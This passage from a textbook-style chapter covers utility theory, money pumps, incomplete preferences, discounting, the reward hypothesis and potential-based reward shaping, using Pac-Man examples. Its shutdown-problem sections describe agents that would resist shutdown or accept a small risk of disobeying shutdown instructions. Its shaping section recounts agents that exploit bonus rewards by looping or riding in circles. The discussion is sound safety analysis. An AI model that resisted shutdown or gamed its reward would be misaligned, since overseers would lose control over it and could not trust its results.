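| Continuity | If L ≻ M ≻ N, then M ∼ pL + (1 − p)N for some p strictly between 0 and 1 | Some mixture of the better and the worse is exactly as good as the one in between. |
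| Independence | L ≽ M exactly when pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N, for every N and every p above 0 | Mixing the same third lottery into both, in the same proportion, doesn't affect which one the agent prefers. |

If an agent's preferences obey all four axioms, there is a utility function u such that the agent likes L at least as much as M exactly when L's expected utility is at least as high as M's.

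The proof constructs u from gambles. Give the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. By continuity, the agent is indifferent between any outcome in between and some gamble between the best and the worst. The outcome's utility is the chance of getting the best outcome in that gamble. In the Pac-Man example, the best outcome is 30 points and the worst is none. An agent that maximizes expected points is indifferent between a sure 10 points and a one-in-three chance of 30, so its utility for 10 points is about 0.33. The square-root agent's utility for 10 points is √10/√30, or about 0.58.

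The next step turns every lottery into a single chance of the best outcome. Take a lottery with a 0.4 chance of 10 points, a 0.3 chance of 30 and a 0.3 chance of nothing. By independence, the square-root agent is indifferent to replacing the 10 points with a 0.58 chance of 30. The lottery now gives 30 points with probability 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.58 = 0.53 and nothing otherwise, and 0.53 is also its expected utility. Once all lotteries are reduced this way, they differ only in their chance of the best outcome, and the agent prefers the higher chance. This step assumes that the agent cares only about the final probabilities, so the theorem doesn't cover agents that enjoy gambling for its own sake.

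The choice of 1 and 0 for the best and worst outcomes was arbitrary. If the best outcome had utility 65 and the worst 5, the agent that goes by points would have to value 10 points at ⅓ × 65 + ⅔ × 5 = 25, as in the doubled scale above. Once a zero point and a unit are chosen, the agent's preferences determine every other utility. Any other utility function that represents the same preferences has the form au + b, with a above 0. Because the zero point and unit are arbitrary for each agent, the theorem gives no way to compare one agent's utilities with another's.

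### Having a utility function without computing one

The theorem shows that any agent that obeys the axioms can be represented as maximising expected utility. It assumes that the agent obeys them, and whether the agent *should* is a separate question about rationality. The agent also need not *compute* expected utilities internally. The reflex vacuum cleaner, for example, is rational without doing so. Tests of whether a language model's choices are consistent mainly address whether the model can be represented this way.

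Any program can be described as maximising expected utility if we choose the utility function to fit its behaviour. For example, GoWestAgent moves Pac-Man west whenever he can go that way and otherwise stops. It maximises expected utility if every game played this way has a utility of 1 and every other game has a utility of 0. Calling an agent a utility maximiser is therefore informative only if we limit which differences between outcomes can affect utility, such as by counting only the final score.

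### Measuring a utility

The proof also provides a way to measure someone's utilities. An experimenter picks a best and a worst outcome, then offers the person a choice between the outcome of interest and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. The experimenter adjusts p until the person is indifferent, and that value of p is the outcome's utility on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). If each question halves the remaining range, ten questions determine the utility to within 0.001.

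Zhu's example is a choice between paying $30 and taking a one-in-a-million risk of instant death. Someone who is indifferent has a utility of 0.999999 for paying $30, on a scale where paying nothing is 1 and death is 0. Death is so much worse than losing $30 that the difference between paying $30 and paying $60 shows up only in the sixth decimal place. Few people can judge their own preferences that finely, so it is better to measure small losses on a scale with a less extreme worst case.

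With money, the questioner can fix the gamble and vary the sure amount instead. An even chance of $1,000 or nothing is worth $500 on average, but Zhu estimates that most people would accept $400 in its place. If $1,000 has a utility of 1 and nothing has a utility of 0, then $400 has a utility of 0.5, so the first $400 is worth as much as the next $600. Such a person would give up $100 on average to avoid the risk, and the insurance industry depends on this willingness.

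The method assumes that people obey the axioms, and often they don't. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described a pattern of choices that breaks independence. In Zhu's version, most people prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. If $0 has a utility of 0, the first preference requires

u($3,000) > 0.8 · u($4,000)

The second requires 0.25 · u($3,000) < 0.2 · u($4,000). Multiplying both sides by 4 gives u($3,000) < 0.8 · u($4,000), which contradicts the first. So a questioner who used sure amounts would get a higher utility for $3,000 than one who used only gambles.

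### Deriving the probabilities as well

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries have known probabilities, like rolls of a die. But Pac-Man is not given the probability that a ghost will turn left. Savage's theorem derives both the agent's probabilities and its utilities from its preferences.

We can infer Pac-Man's probabilities by offering him the same prize on different events. Suppose he would rather win 100 points if the ghost comes left than win them if it stays away. Then he presumably thinks the ghost is more likely to come left than to stay away. To get a number, we can compare this event with sets of equally likely outcomes. Ten coin tosses have 1,024 possible sequences, and Pac-Man treats them as equally likely if he doesn't care which one wins him the prize. If he would rather bet on the ghost coming left than on any 102 of the sequences, but would rather bet on 103 sequences than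 on the ghost, his probability that it comes left is between 0.0996 and 0.1006. One of Savage's axioms guarantees that events can be divided finely enough for this.

Another axiom, the sure-thing principle, plays the same role as the independence axiom. If two acts have the same outcome whenever an event doesn't happen, that shared outcome must not affect which act the agent prefers. If an agent's preferences obey all of Savage's axioms, exactly one set of probabilities represents them, together with a utility function that is again unique except for its zero point and unit.

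The method also requires each outcome to be worth the same in every state. Suppose Pac-Man prefers to bet that the ghost will stay away. He may think it is unlikely to come, or he may be fairly sure it is coming but place no value on winning 100 points just as it eats him. We can't tell which explanation is right from the bet alone, and Savage's axioms rule out the second by assumption.

### Money pumps

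The usual argument for obeying such axioms is that an agent would otherwise pay for nothing. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines a professor in 1955 choosing among three contracts: A, a full professorship at $5,000; B, an associate professorship at $5,500; and C, an assistant professorship at $6,000. The professor prefers A to B and B to C, because each step up in rank costs only $500, but prefers C to A, because $1,000 is a lot of money. The dean first offers A, then offers to swap A for C, C for B, and B for A, charging $20 each time. The professor accepts every swap and ends up with the original contract, $60 poorer.

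A professor who saw all the offers coming could stop partway. Gustafsson grants this and rearranges the offers so that foresight doesn't help. With the dean's contracts, and A in hand at the start, the new sequence runs as follows:

1. The professor can pay $20 to keep A, which ends the bargaining.
2. If the professor declines, the dean offers to swap A for B, which also ends it.
3. If the professor declines again, the dean offers to swap A for C.

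We can work backwards from the last offer. At step 3 the professor would accept C, since C beats A. The choice at step 2 is therefore between B now and C later, and the professor would take B. So the choice at step 1 is between A minus $20 and B. The professor pays if the preference for A over B is worth more than $20, even though refusing all three offers would have kept A for free.

Gustafsson spells out what the argument assumes. The agent judges each choice only by what it can still reach from there. Knowingly paying for something one could have kept for free is irrational. And if some possible situation would force an agent with certain preferences to act irrationally, those preferences are irrational even if the situation never arises. Because of this last assumption, the argument concerns what rationality requires, not whether agents with circular preferences will lose money, since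 most of them will never be offered the trades that would exploit them.

An agent that violates independence can also be money-pumped. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky built such a pump from Allais's pattern in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), using larger sums than these. Suppose you have a 25% chance of winning a prize, and a switch determines whether the prize is $3,000 or an 80% chance of $4,000. The switch is set to $3,000. Flipping it would replace your 25% chance of $3,000 with a 20% chance of $4,000, which you prefer, so you pay a penny to flip it. If you then learn that you have won the prize, you prefer the certain $3,000 and pay another penny to flip the switch back. Whether or not you win, you would have done better to leave the switch alone.

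If you foresaw the second flip, you would save the first penny. But suppose the switch starts on the gamble. You know you will be tempted to flip it if you win, so you would pay a penny now to have it glued in place, although you could get the same result for free by leaving it alone. A *resolute* agent, which picks a plan and sticks to it, leaves the switch alone. It escapes the pump, but it may have to act against the preference it has at the time, and Gustafsson rejects resoluteness as a defence.

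Others defend Allais's pattern by redescribing the outcomes. Getting nothing after turning down a sure $3,000 comes with regret, so it may count as a worse outcome than getting nothing when no sure amount was on offer. This is reasonable up to a point, but if every difference counts, anyone can defend any choice this way, just as GoWestAgent counted as perfectly rational. Gustafsson would treat two outcomes as different only if it is rational to care about the difference, so the dispute is then about what it is rational to care about.

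### Yudkowsky and Thornley on coherence

Yudkowsky's essay concludes from such cases that if an agent isn't wasting things it wants, outsiders can view it as maximising expected utility. The essay attributes this to a large family of "coherence theorems". In one example, which involves no gambles, Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades all 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples and another for 3 apples. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, having lost 3 apples for nothing. She gave 4 apples for each orange but later accepted only 2 apples for one and 3 for another, so no fixed relative value of the two fruits fits all her trades.

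In Yudkowsky's example, a hospital administrator who saves as many lives as possible on a fixed budget will behave roughly as if each life had a consistent price, but need not have any price in mind. If the administrator funds everything that costs less than $500,000 per life and nothing above $600,000, with no options in between, a price of $510,000 fits those choices as well as one of $590,000. Yudkowsky also suggests that people may be unable to spot any mistakes an advanced AI makes, so it would look coherent to them.

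In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley replies that Yudkowsky's argument depends on a claim no theorem establishes, that an agent which can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to choose a strategy that is worse than another available one. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem starts from axioms about preferences and doesn't refer to bad strategies or exploitation. Money-pump arguments do, but they rest on further assumptions that an agent might not satisfy.

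Defenders of Yudkowsky answer that critics are wrong to focus on the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. The essay itself refers to Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, under which any rule for acting on observations either matches Bayesian reasoning from some starting probabilities or does worse than a rule that matches it. Thornley replies that Wald's theorem already assumes complete and transitive preferences over the results in each circumstance, so it can't show that an agent needs them.

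Thornley seems right about the theorems. Yudkowsky concedes in a footnote that the essay's examples are intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist, not proofs of one. It is harder to say whether real agents will end up coherent anyway. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, an introduction to the subject for mathematicians, gives two reasons to expect it. Competition may weed out agents that others can exploit, and reinforcement learning trains agents on a numerical objective. The first reason depends on how often agents meet exploiters, which Gustafsson deliberately leaves aside in his argument. As for the second, Levine notes that training an agent on an objective doesn't guarantee that it will adopt the objective as its own.

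### Preferences with gaps

The dispute is sharpest over completeness. Gustafsson's example is someone who has to choose between an apple and an orange, doesn't prefer either, and yet isn't indifferent. If the apple were bruised, someone who had been indifferent would take the orange, but someone with a gap in their preferences still couldn't rank the two, even though they prefer a fresh apple to a bruised one. Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013), in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, argue that such gaps are very common in ordinary life and that standard theory gives no guidance to people who have them.

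Nau's *The shape of incomplete preferences* shows that, under suitable axioms, a set of probability and utility pairs can represent the preferences of an agent that cannot rank some options against each other. The agent prefers one option to another only when that option has higher expected utility under every pair in the set.

The money pump against gaps in preferences is weaker than the one against circular preferences. Suppose you swap a fresh apple for an orange, then the orange for a bruised apple. Your preferences permit both swaps, yet you end up worse off. But you didn't have to make the second swap, so a trader who tries this may end up with your fresh apple while you keep the orange. Thornley proposes a rule that blocks the pump entirely, which is never to choose an option worse than one you turned down earlier. Under this rule, you refuse the bruised apple because you gave up the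 fresh one. Your choice then depends on your past as well as your current options, which Gustafsson's assumptions rule out.

Wentworth and Lorell (2023) give a different argument against gaps in an agent's preferences in *Why Not Subagents?*. They imagine two friends, John and David, who order pizza together and can each veto a change.

| | John's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
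| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but have no preference between anchovy and either of the others. If they have mushroom, John vetoes a swap to anchovy, and if they have anchovy, David vetoes a swap to pepperoni. Both could gain from a deal in which each sometimes gives up his veto, with the probabilities set so that they end up with anchovy as often as before. If the deal moves them from mushroom to anchovy in 10% of cases and from anchovy to pepperoni in another 10%, they end up with mushroom 10% less often and pepperoni 10% more often, and each gains 0.1 on average. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that agents with such gaps in their preferences have a reason to fill them. They also acknowledge unresolved problems. For example, the friends look ahead when they make the deal but not when they trade, and they must agree on which offers are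 likely to come.

Petersen (2023) disputes the conclusion in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. Petersen's agents choose among whole plans and break ties by excluding any plan that was worse than another acceptable plan at an earlier point. Petersen proves that these agents never accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain, even under uncertainty, and that their preferences still have gaps. John and David do badly because they refuse every swap between pizzas they can't compare, but an agent with gaps in its preferences doesn't have to follow that rule.

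A remaining worry is that an agent that follows through on its plans will gradually come to act as if it had no gaps. Petersen likens the agent to a mule that can't compare hay with water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, its destination is predictable, but it could equally well have set off towards the water. A commenter on Petersen's post objected that the gaps still get filled, just at the start. The objection has some force if we care about how the agent behaves for the rest of its life, since one arbitrary choice at the beginning could determine that.

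AI safety researchers care about this because of the shutdown problem, which is how to design a useful agent that neither prevents nor causes its off button being pressed. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out Thornley's result that, under certain conditions on its preferences and planning, an agent will act on whatever preference it has between being shut down and staying on. Thornley therefore proposes agents with no such preference. Indifference wouldn't be enough, because an agent indifferent between stopping at noon and stopping at five would resist the noon shutdown to gain one extra pellet. If the agent has a gap between the two options instead, adding a pellet to the later one doesn't make the agent prefer it.

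In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) make a different case for gaps, based on the preferences of the people who train AI. Developers often show people two answers from a language model and have them pick the better one. Someone who can't compare the two must pick anyway, and may pick the other one next time. A system learning from these choices would treat the reversal as a mistake. In the paper's model, a robot always defers to a fully rational human, but it may stop deferring to one who seems to make mistakes. Letting people answer "I can't compare these" removes this false evidence of mistakes. This is a good reason to record gaps in human preferences, but it doesn't show that the AI needs gaps of its own.

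### Infinite differences in importance

The continuity axiom implies that you would accept some chance of death to save a penny, if the chance were small enough. Many people find that absurd, though they accept a small risk of death when they cross a busy road to buy something cheaper. Gustafsson finds only an "almost" money-pump argument for continuity, so an agent that violates it may lose nothing.

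A Pac-Man whose preferences violate continuity might compare moves first by the chance of survival and use points only to break ties. At the junction, he would give up the pellet to avoid even a one-in-a-billion chance of a ghost. These preferences are complete and transitive and obey independence, but no single utility function can represent them, because no number of pellets makes up for any added risk of death. Representing them takes two numbers for each outcome, called lexicographic utilities, which are compared in order, like the first and second letters of words in a dictionary.

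Benavoli and colleagues want to use lexicographic utilities for shutdown instructions, so that obeying them takes absolute priority over the AI's current task. With ordinary utilities, a large enough gain on the task can outweigh any finite penalty for disobeying. Suppose disobeying carries a penalty of 10,000 and finishing the task is worth 100. The AI won't openly disobey, but it will accept any plan that finishes the task with less than a 1% chance of disobeying. Raising the penalty to a million only lowers that threshold to 0.01%, whereas a lexicographic utility rules out accepting any added chance of disobeying in exchange for progress on the task.

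Whether safety requires giving absolute priority to obeying shutdown instructions depends on whether a small enough threshold would be safe enough. Absolute priority would also mean that the task almost never affects what the AI chooses, because almost anything it does could slightly change the chance that a shutdown instruction gets through, and these tiny differences would decide nearly every choice.

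The natural fix is to ignore small differences in risk, but this can bring back circular preferences. Suppose the AI treats risks of disobeying as equal if they differ by less than one in a million. Plan 1 has no risk and is worth 0 on the task, plan 2 has a risk of 0.6 in a million and is worth 1, and plan 3 has a risk of 1.2 in a million and is worth 2. The AI prefers plan 2 to plan 1 and plan 3 to plan 2, because it treats the risks in each pair as equal and chooses the plan worth more on the task. But it prefers plan 1 to plan 3, because their risks differ by more than one in a million. It is then in the same position as the professor with three contracts.

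## Scoring a long sequence of actions

A utility function gives each outcome a number, but the outcome of a game of Pac-Man is a long history of states and moves. There are too many possible histories to score one by one. The game's software instead scores each step and adds up the scores, and most of reinforcement learning works the same way.

### From histories to steps

We can always divide a utility for whole histories among the steps. Let h be the history so far and t the next step. The reward for t is the change in utility that it brings:

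r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

If Pac-Man's score rises from 120 to 129, the reward for that step is 9. The rewards for a whole game add up to the utility of the game, because each running total in between is added once and subtracted once.

The drawback is that this reward can depend on everything in h, as Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) point out in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. For the earlier agent, whose utility is the square root of its points, the first pellet is worth √10 = 3.16, while a pellet that takes it from 90 points to 100 is worth only 0.51. In general, calculating such rewards requires remembering the whole game. Reinforcement learning therefore normally uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the present step.

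A Markov decision process, or MDP, puts the same restriction on the environment. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward R(s, a, s′) for that step. The probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so the state has to include everything from the past that still matters. In Pac-Man, for example, a capsule scares the ghosts for 40 moves, so the state must include how many of those moves are left.

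The return is the sum of the rewards from now on. Each reward is multiplied by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, for every step of delay:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The value of a state under a policy is the expected return of an agent that starts there and follows the policy. A value function gives this number for every state. The optimal value function, V\*, gives the value under the best possible policy, and it satisfies an equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

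V\*(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [R(s, a, s′) + γV\*(s′)]

The sum runs over all possible next states. An agent that knows V\* can choose well by looking only one step ahead, because V\*(s′) already includes the rewards that come after that step.

At the junction, where a pellet and a possible ghost were on the left, the −491 for dying didn't count the pellets Pac-Man would have eaten later if he had survived. The Bellman equation includes them. Suppose the rest of the game is worth 300 points on average from either square, with no discounting. Going left is then worth 0.9 × (9 + 300) + 0.1 × (−491) = 229, and going right is worth −1 + 300 = 299. Going right is now better by 70 points instead of 40. The ghost probability at which the two moves are equal falls from 2% to 10/(500 + 300) = 1.25%, so Pac-Man should take fewer risks when the rest of the game is worth more.

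### The discount factor

With a discount factor of 0.9, a 500-point win twenty steps away is worth 500 × 0.9²⁰, or about 61 points now. With a factor of 0.99, it is worth about 409. If the win is 100 steps away, it is worth about 0.01 points with a factor of 0.9 and 183 with a factor of 0.99. A Pac-Man agent with a factor of 0.9 would rather have 10 points now than 500 points 38 steps from now.

Discounting can change which route is best. In the earlier choice between a capsule and a row of pellets, the capsule route earned 194 points over six moves and the pellets earned 54. The 200 points for the ghost arrive only on the last move. With a discount factor of 0.9, the capsule route still scores higher, 113 to 42. With a factor of 0.5, the capsule route is worth about 4 and the pellets about 18, so Pac-Man eats the pellets.

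One reason to discount is that some tasks never end. A reward of −1 at every step forever has no finite total without discounting, but with a discount factor γ the total is −1/(1 − γ), which is −10 for γ = 0.9 and −100 for γ = 0.99. Discounting can also represent the chance that the task stops. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) note in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* that a designer can get the effect of a discount factor by changing the probability that the process ends at each step. A factor of 0.9 corresponds to a 10% chance of ending. Pac-Man's game has no such built-in chance, so an agent that discounts its points has a different objective from maximizing the average score, though the best policy may be the same for both.

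### Paying only for a win

The DTU course page includes the question of what the average reward would mean if Pac-Man got a reward of 1 for winning. If everything else earns 0 and there is no discounting, each game has a return of 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. The average return is then the fraction of games won, and the expected return is the probability of winning.

Pellets then matter only because eating all of them wins the game, and scared ghosts only because eating one may make the maze safer. Speed doesn't matter, so Pac-Man would accept a 1,000-step detour to raise his chance of winning from 90% to 91%. Under the usual scoring, that detour loses 1,000 points, while turning one death in a hundred games into a win gains only about 10 points per game, plus a few pellets. Dying and wandering the maze forever are also equally bad, since both earn 0.

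Adding a discount factor makes speed matter again. With a factor of 0.99, a win after 100 steps is worth 0.37 and a win after 200 steps is worth 0.13. A 40% chance of the faster win is worth about 0.15, so Pac-Man would choose it over a guaranteed win after 200 steps. A designer who only wants Pac-Man to win should therefore be careful about adding a discount factor for convenience.

### The reward hypothesis

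Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, proposed that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number, the reward, that the agent receives over time. This is called the reward hypothesis.

Bowling and colleagues worked out the conditions under which the hypothesis is true. They treat a goal as a preference between histories, including lotteries over histories, that doesn't depend on which environment the agent is in. If the reward may depend on the whole history, the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms are enough, because the differences in utility above provide the rewards. A Markov reward requires a fifth axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Let A and B be two possible futures and t a step that could come before either. In terms of utilities, the axiom is

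u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) · [u(A) − u(B)]

where γ(t) is between 0 and 1 and depends only on t. If A is worth 100 more than B, and γ(t) is 0.9, then A must be worth 90 more than B after the step. Putting the same step in front of two futures can shrink the difference between them, but can't reverse it.

To see how this produces rewards, let B be the empty history, with a utility of 0. The equation becomes

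u(t, then A) = u(t) + γ(t) · u(A)

The utility of a history is therefore the utility of its first step, which serves as the reward, plus the discounted utility of the rest. Applying the same rule to each remaining step gives the return. Here the discount factor comes from the agent's preferences and may differ from step to step.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh start from a weaker condition, memorylessness, under which the past never affects how the agent ranks its possible futures. The square-root agent violates this condition because with no points it prefers a sure 10 points to an even chance of 30, but with 1,000 points it prefers the gamble. Under memorylessness, every step has a reward and a positive multiplier that applies to everything afterwards. The multiplier can be above 1, as with a bonus item that doubled all of Pac-Man's later points.

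A plain sum of rewards requires a stronger condition, additivity. Suppose two gambles each have a probability p of starting with the same opening moves. Replacing that opening with another one that ends in the same state must not change which gamble the agent prefers, even if the other parts of the gambles have nothing in common. It follows that the agent must be indifferent between these two coin flips:

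- heads gives step t followed by future A, and tails gives nothing;
- heads gives step t alone, and tails gives future A alone.

If r is the reward for t and m is its multiplier, indifference between the two flips requires r + m · u(A) = r + u(A), so m must be 1. The doubling item violates this because its multiplier is 2. If picking it up earns nothing by itself and A is worth 100 points, the first flip is worth 100 points on average and the second is worth 50.

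A simple remedy for both the square-root agent and the doubling item is to put the missing information into the state. If the state includes the score so far, or whether Pac-Man has picked up the item, a Markov reward can depend on it. However, this increases the number of states, and tracking a score with 1,000 possible values could multiply it by 1,000.

### A task with no Markov reward

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes a designer who knows which policies she would accept and looks for a Markov reward that makes a learning agent prefer exactly those. The paper proves that if the states are fixed, no such reward exists for some tasks.

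The main example has two states and two actions, and the agent must use each action in exactly one state. In a Pac-Man version, Pac-Man passes two junctions in a row and must turn left at one and right at the other, in either order. At each junction, both turns lead to the same next place. Let a and b be the rewards for turning left and right at the first junction, and c and d the same rewards at the second.

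| First turn | Second turn | Acceptable? | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Right | Yes | a + d |
| Right | Left | Yes | b + c |
| Left | Left | No | a + c |
| Right | Right | No | b + d |

The two acceptable totals add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the two unacceptable ones, so Alice can't pick numbers that make both acceptable policies score higher than both unacceptable ones. Discounting doesn't help, since it multiplies c and d by the same factor. The task "always move in the same direction" fails for a similar reason. If always going north and always going east are both optimal, so is any mixture of the two.

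These preferences break the fifth axiom, because Pac-Man should prefer to turn right after a left turn and left after a right turn. Including the first turn in the state solves the problem again. Alice can then give Pac-Man 1 point at the second junction for turning the opposite way from the first turn.

Abel and colleagues also give an example in which the acceptable policy differs from an unacceptable one only in a state the agent never reaches. Bowling and colleagues don't count this as a failure of reward, since both policies produce identical histories. That is reasonable if a goal concerns only what happens. But a designer might care what the agent would do in an emergency, even if the emergency never comes, and a sum of received rewards can't express that.

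Inexpressible tasks aren't rare. Abel and colleagues tested random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the tasks had no Markov reward, and the share grew as the acceptable policies became more different from one another. If Alice knows a finite environment completely, she can check a task in advance with an efficient algorithm that either finds a suitable reward or shows that there is none. If she doesn't know which of several environments Bob will face, there may be no single reward that works in all of them, even if the task has a suitable reward in each.

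### Is one number enough?

*Reward is enough* (Silver et al., 2021) goes further than Sutton's hypothesis and proposes that maximising reward is enough to produce most or all of the abilities that researchers study in natural and artificial intelligence. A squirrel that maximises food, for instance, needs perception to find nuts, memory to find them again and some social skill to keep other squirrels away from them. The reward can be simple because the complexity comes from the environment.

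Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply in *Scalar reward is not enough* that intelligent agents have several objectives, such as food, safety and company, and that one number can't always represent them. They recommend a vector reward, which is a list with one number for each objective. Silver and colleagues had suggested that a single reward could be a weighted combination of objectives, but weighting makes some compromises impossible to choose. Suppose a taxi has three driving styles, with scores for safety and speed of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). If safety has weight w and speed has weight 1 − w, the weighted scores are 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. At least one of the first two is always 5 or more, so no weighting picks the third style, even though many passengers would prefer it.

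This is a good argument against weighted sums but a weaker one against using a single number at all. A designer could give each trip a utility equal to the lower of its two scores, which makes the third style best. If the state includes both running scores, the taxi can receive that utility as an ordinary reward at the end of the trip.

Vamplew and colleagues make a stronger practical argument about changing goals. A Pac-Man agent that receives separate rewards for pellets and ghosts can learn about both, so it can adapt quickly if the value of a ghost drops from 200 points to 50. An agent that has only received the total has no record of how much of it came from ghosts.

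Some goals, such as lexicographic preferences and limits on averages, can't be represented by any single utility function, however large the state. Suppose a designer wants Pac-Man to score as many points as possible while dying in at most 10% of games. Plan A averages 100 points with deaths in 10% of games, and plan B averages 300 points with deaths in 20%, so the designer picks A. Now suppose a coin flip determines whether Pac-Man follows the chosen plan or plan C, which earns no points and never leads to death. "A or C" averages 50 points with 5% deaths, and "B or C" averages 150 points with 10%. Both meet the limit, so the designer now prefers "B or C". Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that such goals violate independence. The designer could instead set a penalty for dying, as the game does by deducting 500 points, but the penalty that keeps deaths at 10% may be different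 in every maze.

In *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, Skalse and Abate proved that Markov rewards can't express three classes of tasks: tasks with multiple objectives, tasks that require avoiding risk, and "modal" tasks, which concern what is possible, such as always being able to get back to the start. Bowling and colleagues give a simple case involving risk. An agent receives 0 or 1 by chance, then chooses to receive another 0 or 1. If it dislikes variation in the total enough, it picks whichever number brings the total to 1. No Markov reward produces this behaviour unless the state includes the first result.

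The mathematics is therefore largely settled, and the remaining disagreement is about which goals matter. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) argues that anyone who writes down a Markov reward should ask whether the goal satisfies all five axioms. For example, a reward can't represent the view that happiness and justice are incomparable, because it always ranks one above the other or makes them equal. The paper recommends keeping reward as one way to describe goals while looking for others.

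In a 2026 talk, de Font Reaulx questions a different assumption, that the signal an agent learns from is also what it pursues. On this view, biological rewards such as the taste of calories are only evidence about a "basic value" that the mind tries to estimate and optimise, much as light reaching the eye is evidence about objects. This could explain how people come to pursue goals as remote from calories as proving a theorem. If this view is right, a simple reward signal doesn't imply an equally simple goal.

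### Hint rewards

A reward that expresses the goal perfectly may still be hard to learn from. If a Pac-Man agent gets a reward of 1 only for winning, an untrained agent that moves at random may play thousands of games without receiving any reward. Designers therefore often add hints, which is called reward shaping. The agent trains on R + F, where R is the original reward and F is the hint.

Suppose a designer adds 3 points for each step toward the nearest pellet and subtracts none for stepping away. Pac-Man can then keep gaining points by repeatedly stepping toward a pellet and back.

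| | Game only | Bonus with no charge | Bonus with equal charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step toward the pellet | −1 | −1 + 3 = 2 | −1 + 3 = 2 |
| Step back | −1 | −1 | −1 − 3 = −4 |
| Whole loop | −2 | +1 | −2 |

With no charge, each loop earns 3 − 2 = +1. Without discounting, another loop is always worth a point more than stopping, so Pac-Man never has a reason to eat the pellet. Lecture slides by Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quote a 1998 case in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding toward the goal but didn't punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point.

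Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form that hints must take to avoid this. Course slides from Brown University (2024) motivate it, for the case without discounting, with the demand that the hints around any loop add up to zero. Pick a starting state and let Φ(s), the potential of state s, be the total of the hints on a route from the start to s. Any two routes to s must have the same total, because each of them forms a loop with the same way back, and both loops add up to zero. Extending the route by one step to s′ adds the hint for that step, so

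F(s, s′) = Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

If each step toward the pellet raises the potential by 3, each step away must lower it by 3. The loop's total reward is then 3 − 3 − 2 = −2, the same as before the designer added hints.

With discounting, the formula becomes F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Over n steps, from s₀ to sₙ, the discounted hints add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

All the terms in the middle cancel. If the potential is zero whenever the game ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which is the same for every policy, so the hints can't change which policy is best. Setting the potential to zero at the end is easy to forget. If Pac-Man dies beside a pellet and the potential there stays at 9, he gets 9 more points than he would for dying somewhere with zero potential.

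Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh derive the same formula, without discounting, from a condition they call path-obliviousness, which means that an agent cares only about where it starts and ends. The condition fits tennis, where only the result counts, but not gymnastics, where the judges score the whole routine. Potential-based hints are harmless because their total doesn't depend on the route either.

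Ng and colleagues also proved that any other form of hint can make a worse policy look best in some environment. A designer who knows the environment can safely make other changes, such as further lowering the reward for a move that is already a mistake. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes all the reward changes that preserve the best policies. Mannion, Devlin and colleagues, in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, extend the guarantee to vector rewards, where potential-based hints preserve the best available trade-offs.

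A hint can mislead a learner even when it is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. Suppose the potential is −3 times the distance to the nearest pellet, and Pac-Man is one square from a pellet. The next pellet is five squares further on, so eating the first lowers the potential from −3 to −15. Without discounting, that step earns 10 for the pellet, −1 for the time step and −12 for the change in potential, a total of −3, while standing still earns −1. The best policy still eats the pellet, but a learner that has so far learned only about immediate rewards would stop beside it. Adding 15 to the potential for each pellet eaten raises the reward for that step from −3 to 12.

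The ideal potential is V\*. By the Bellman equation, the best move in each state then earns exactly 0 on average and every worse move earns less, so even an agent that looks only at immediate rewards chooses correctly. But a designer who knew V\* wouldn't need to train the agent, so in practice the potential is a rough estimate of V\*. Ng and colleagues tested such an estimate in a grid where each move went in the intended direction about 80% of the time. They estimated the number of steps left as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, and used the negative of that number as the potential. The agent learned much faster, even when they used half the estimate.

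Potential-based hints can also be unnecessary. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora) proves that, for several learning algorithms, these hints lead to the same updates as using the potentials as the agent's initial value estimates. A designer using one of these algorithms can therefore set those estimates before training instead of changing the reward.

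## Computing Pac-Man's next move

An agent with the optimal value function V\* could play perfectly by looking one step ahead, but nobody has V\* for a full game of Pac-Man. Programs approximate it by searching ahead from the current position or by learning from many games.

### Looking one move ahead

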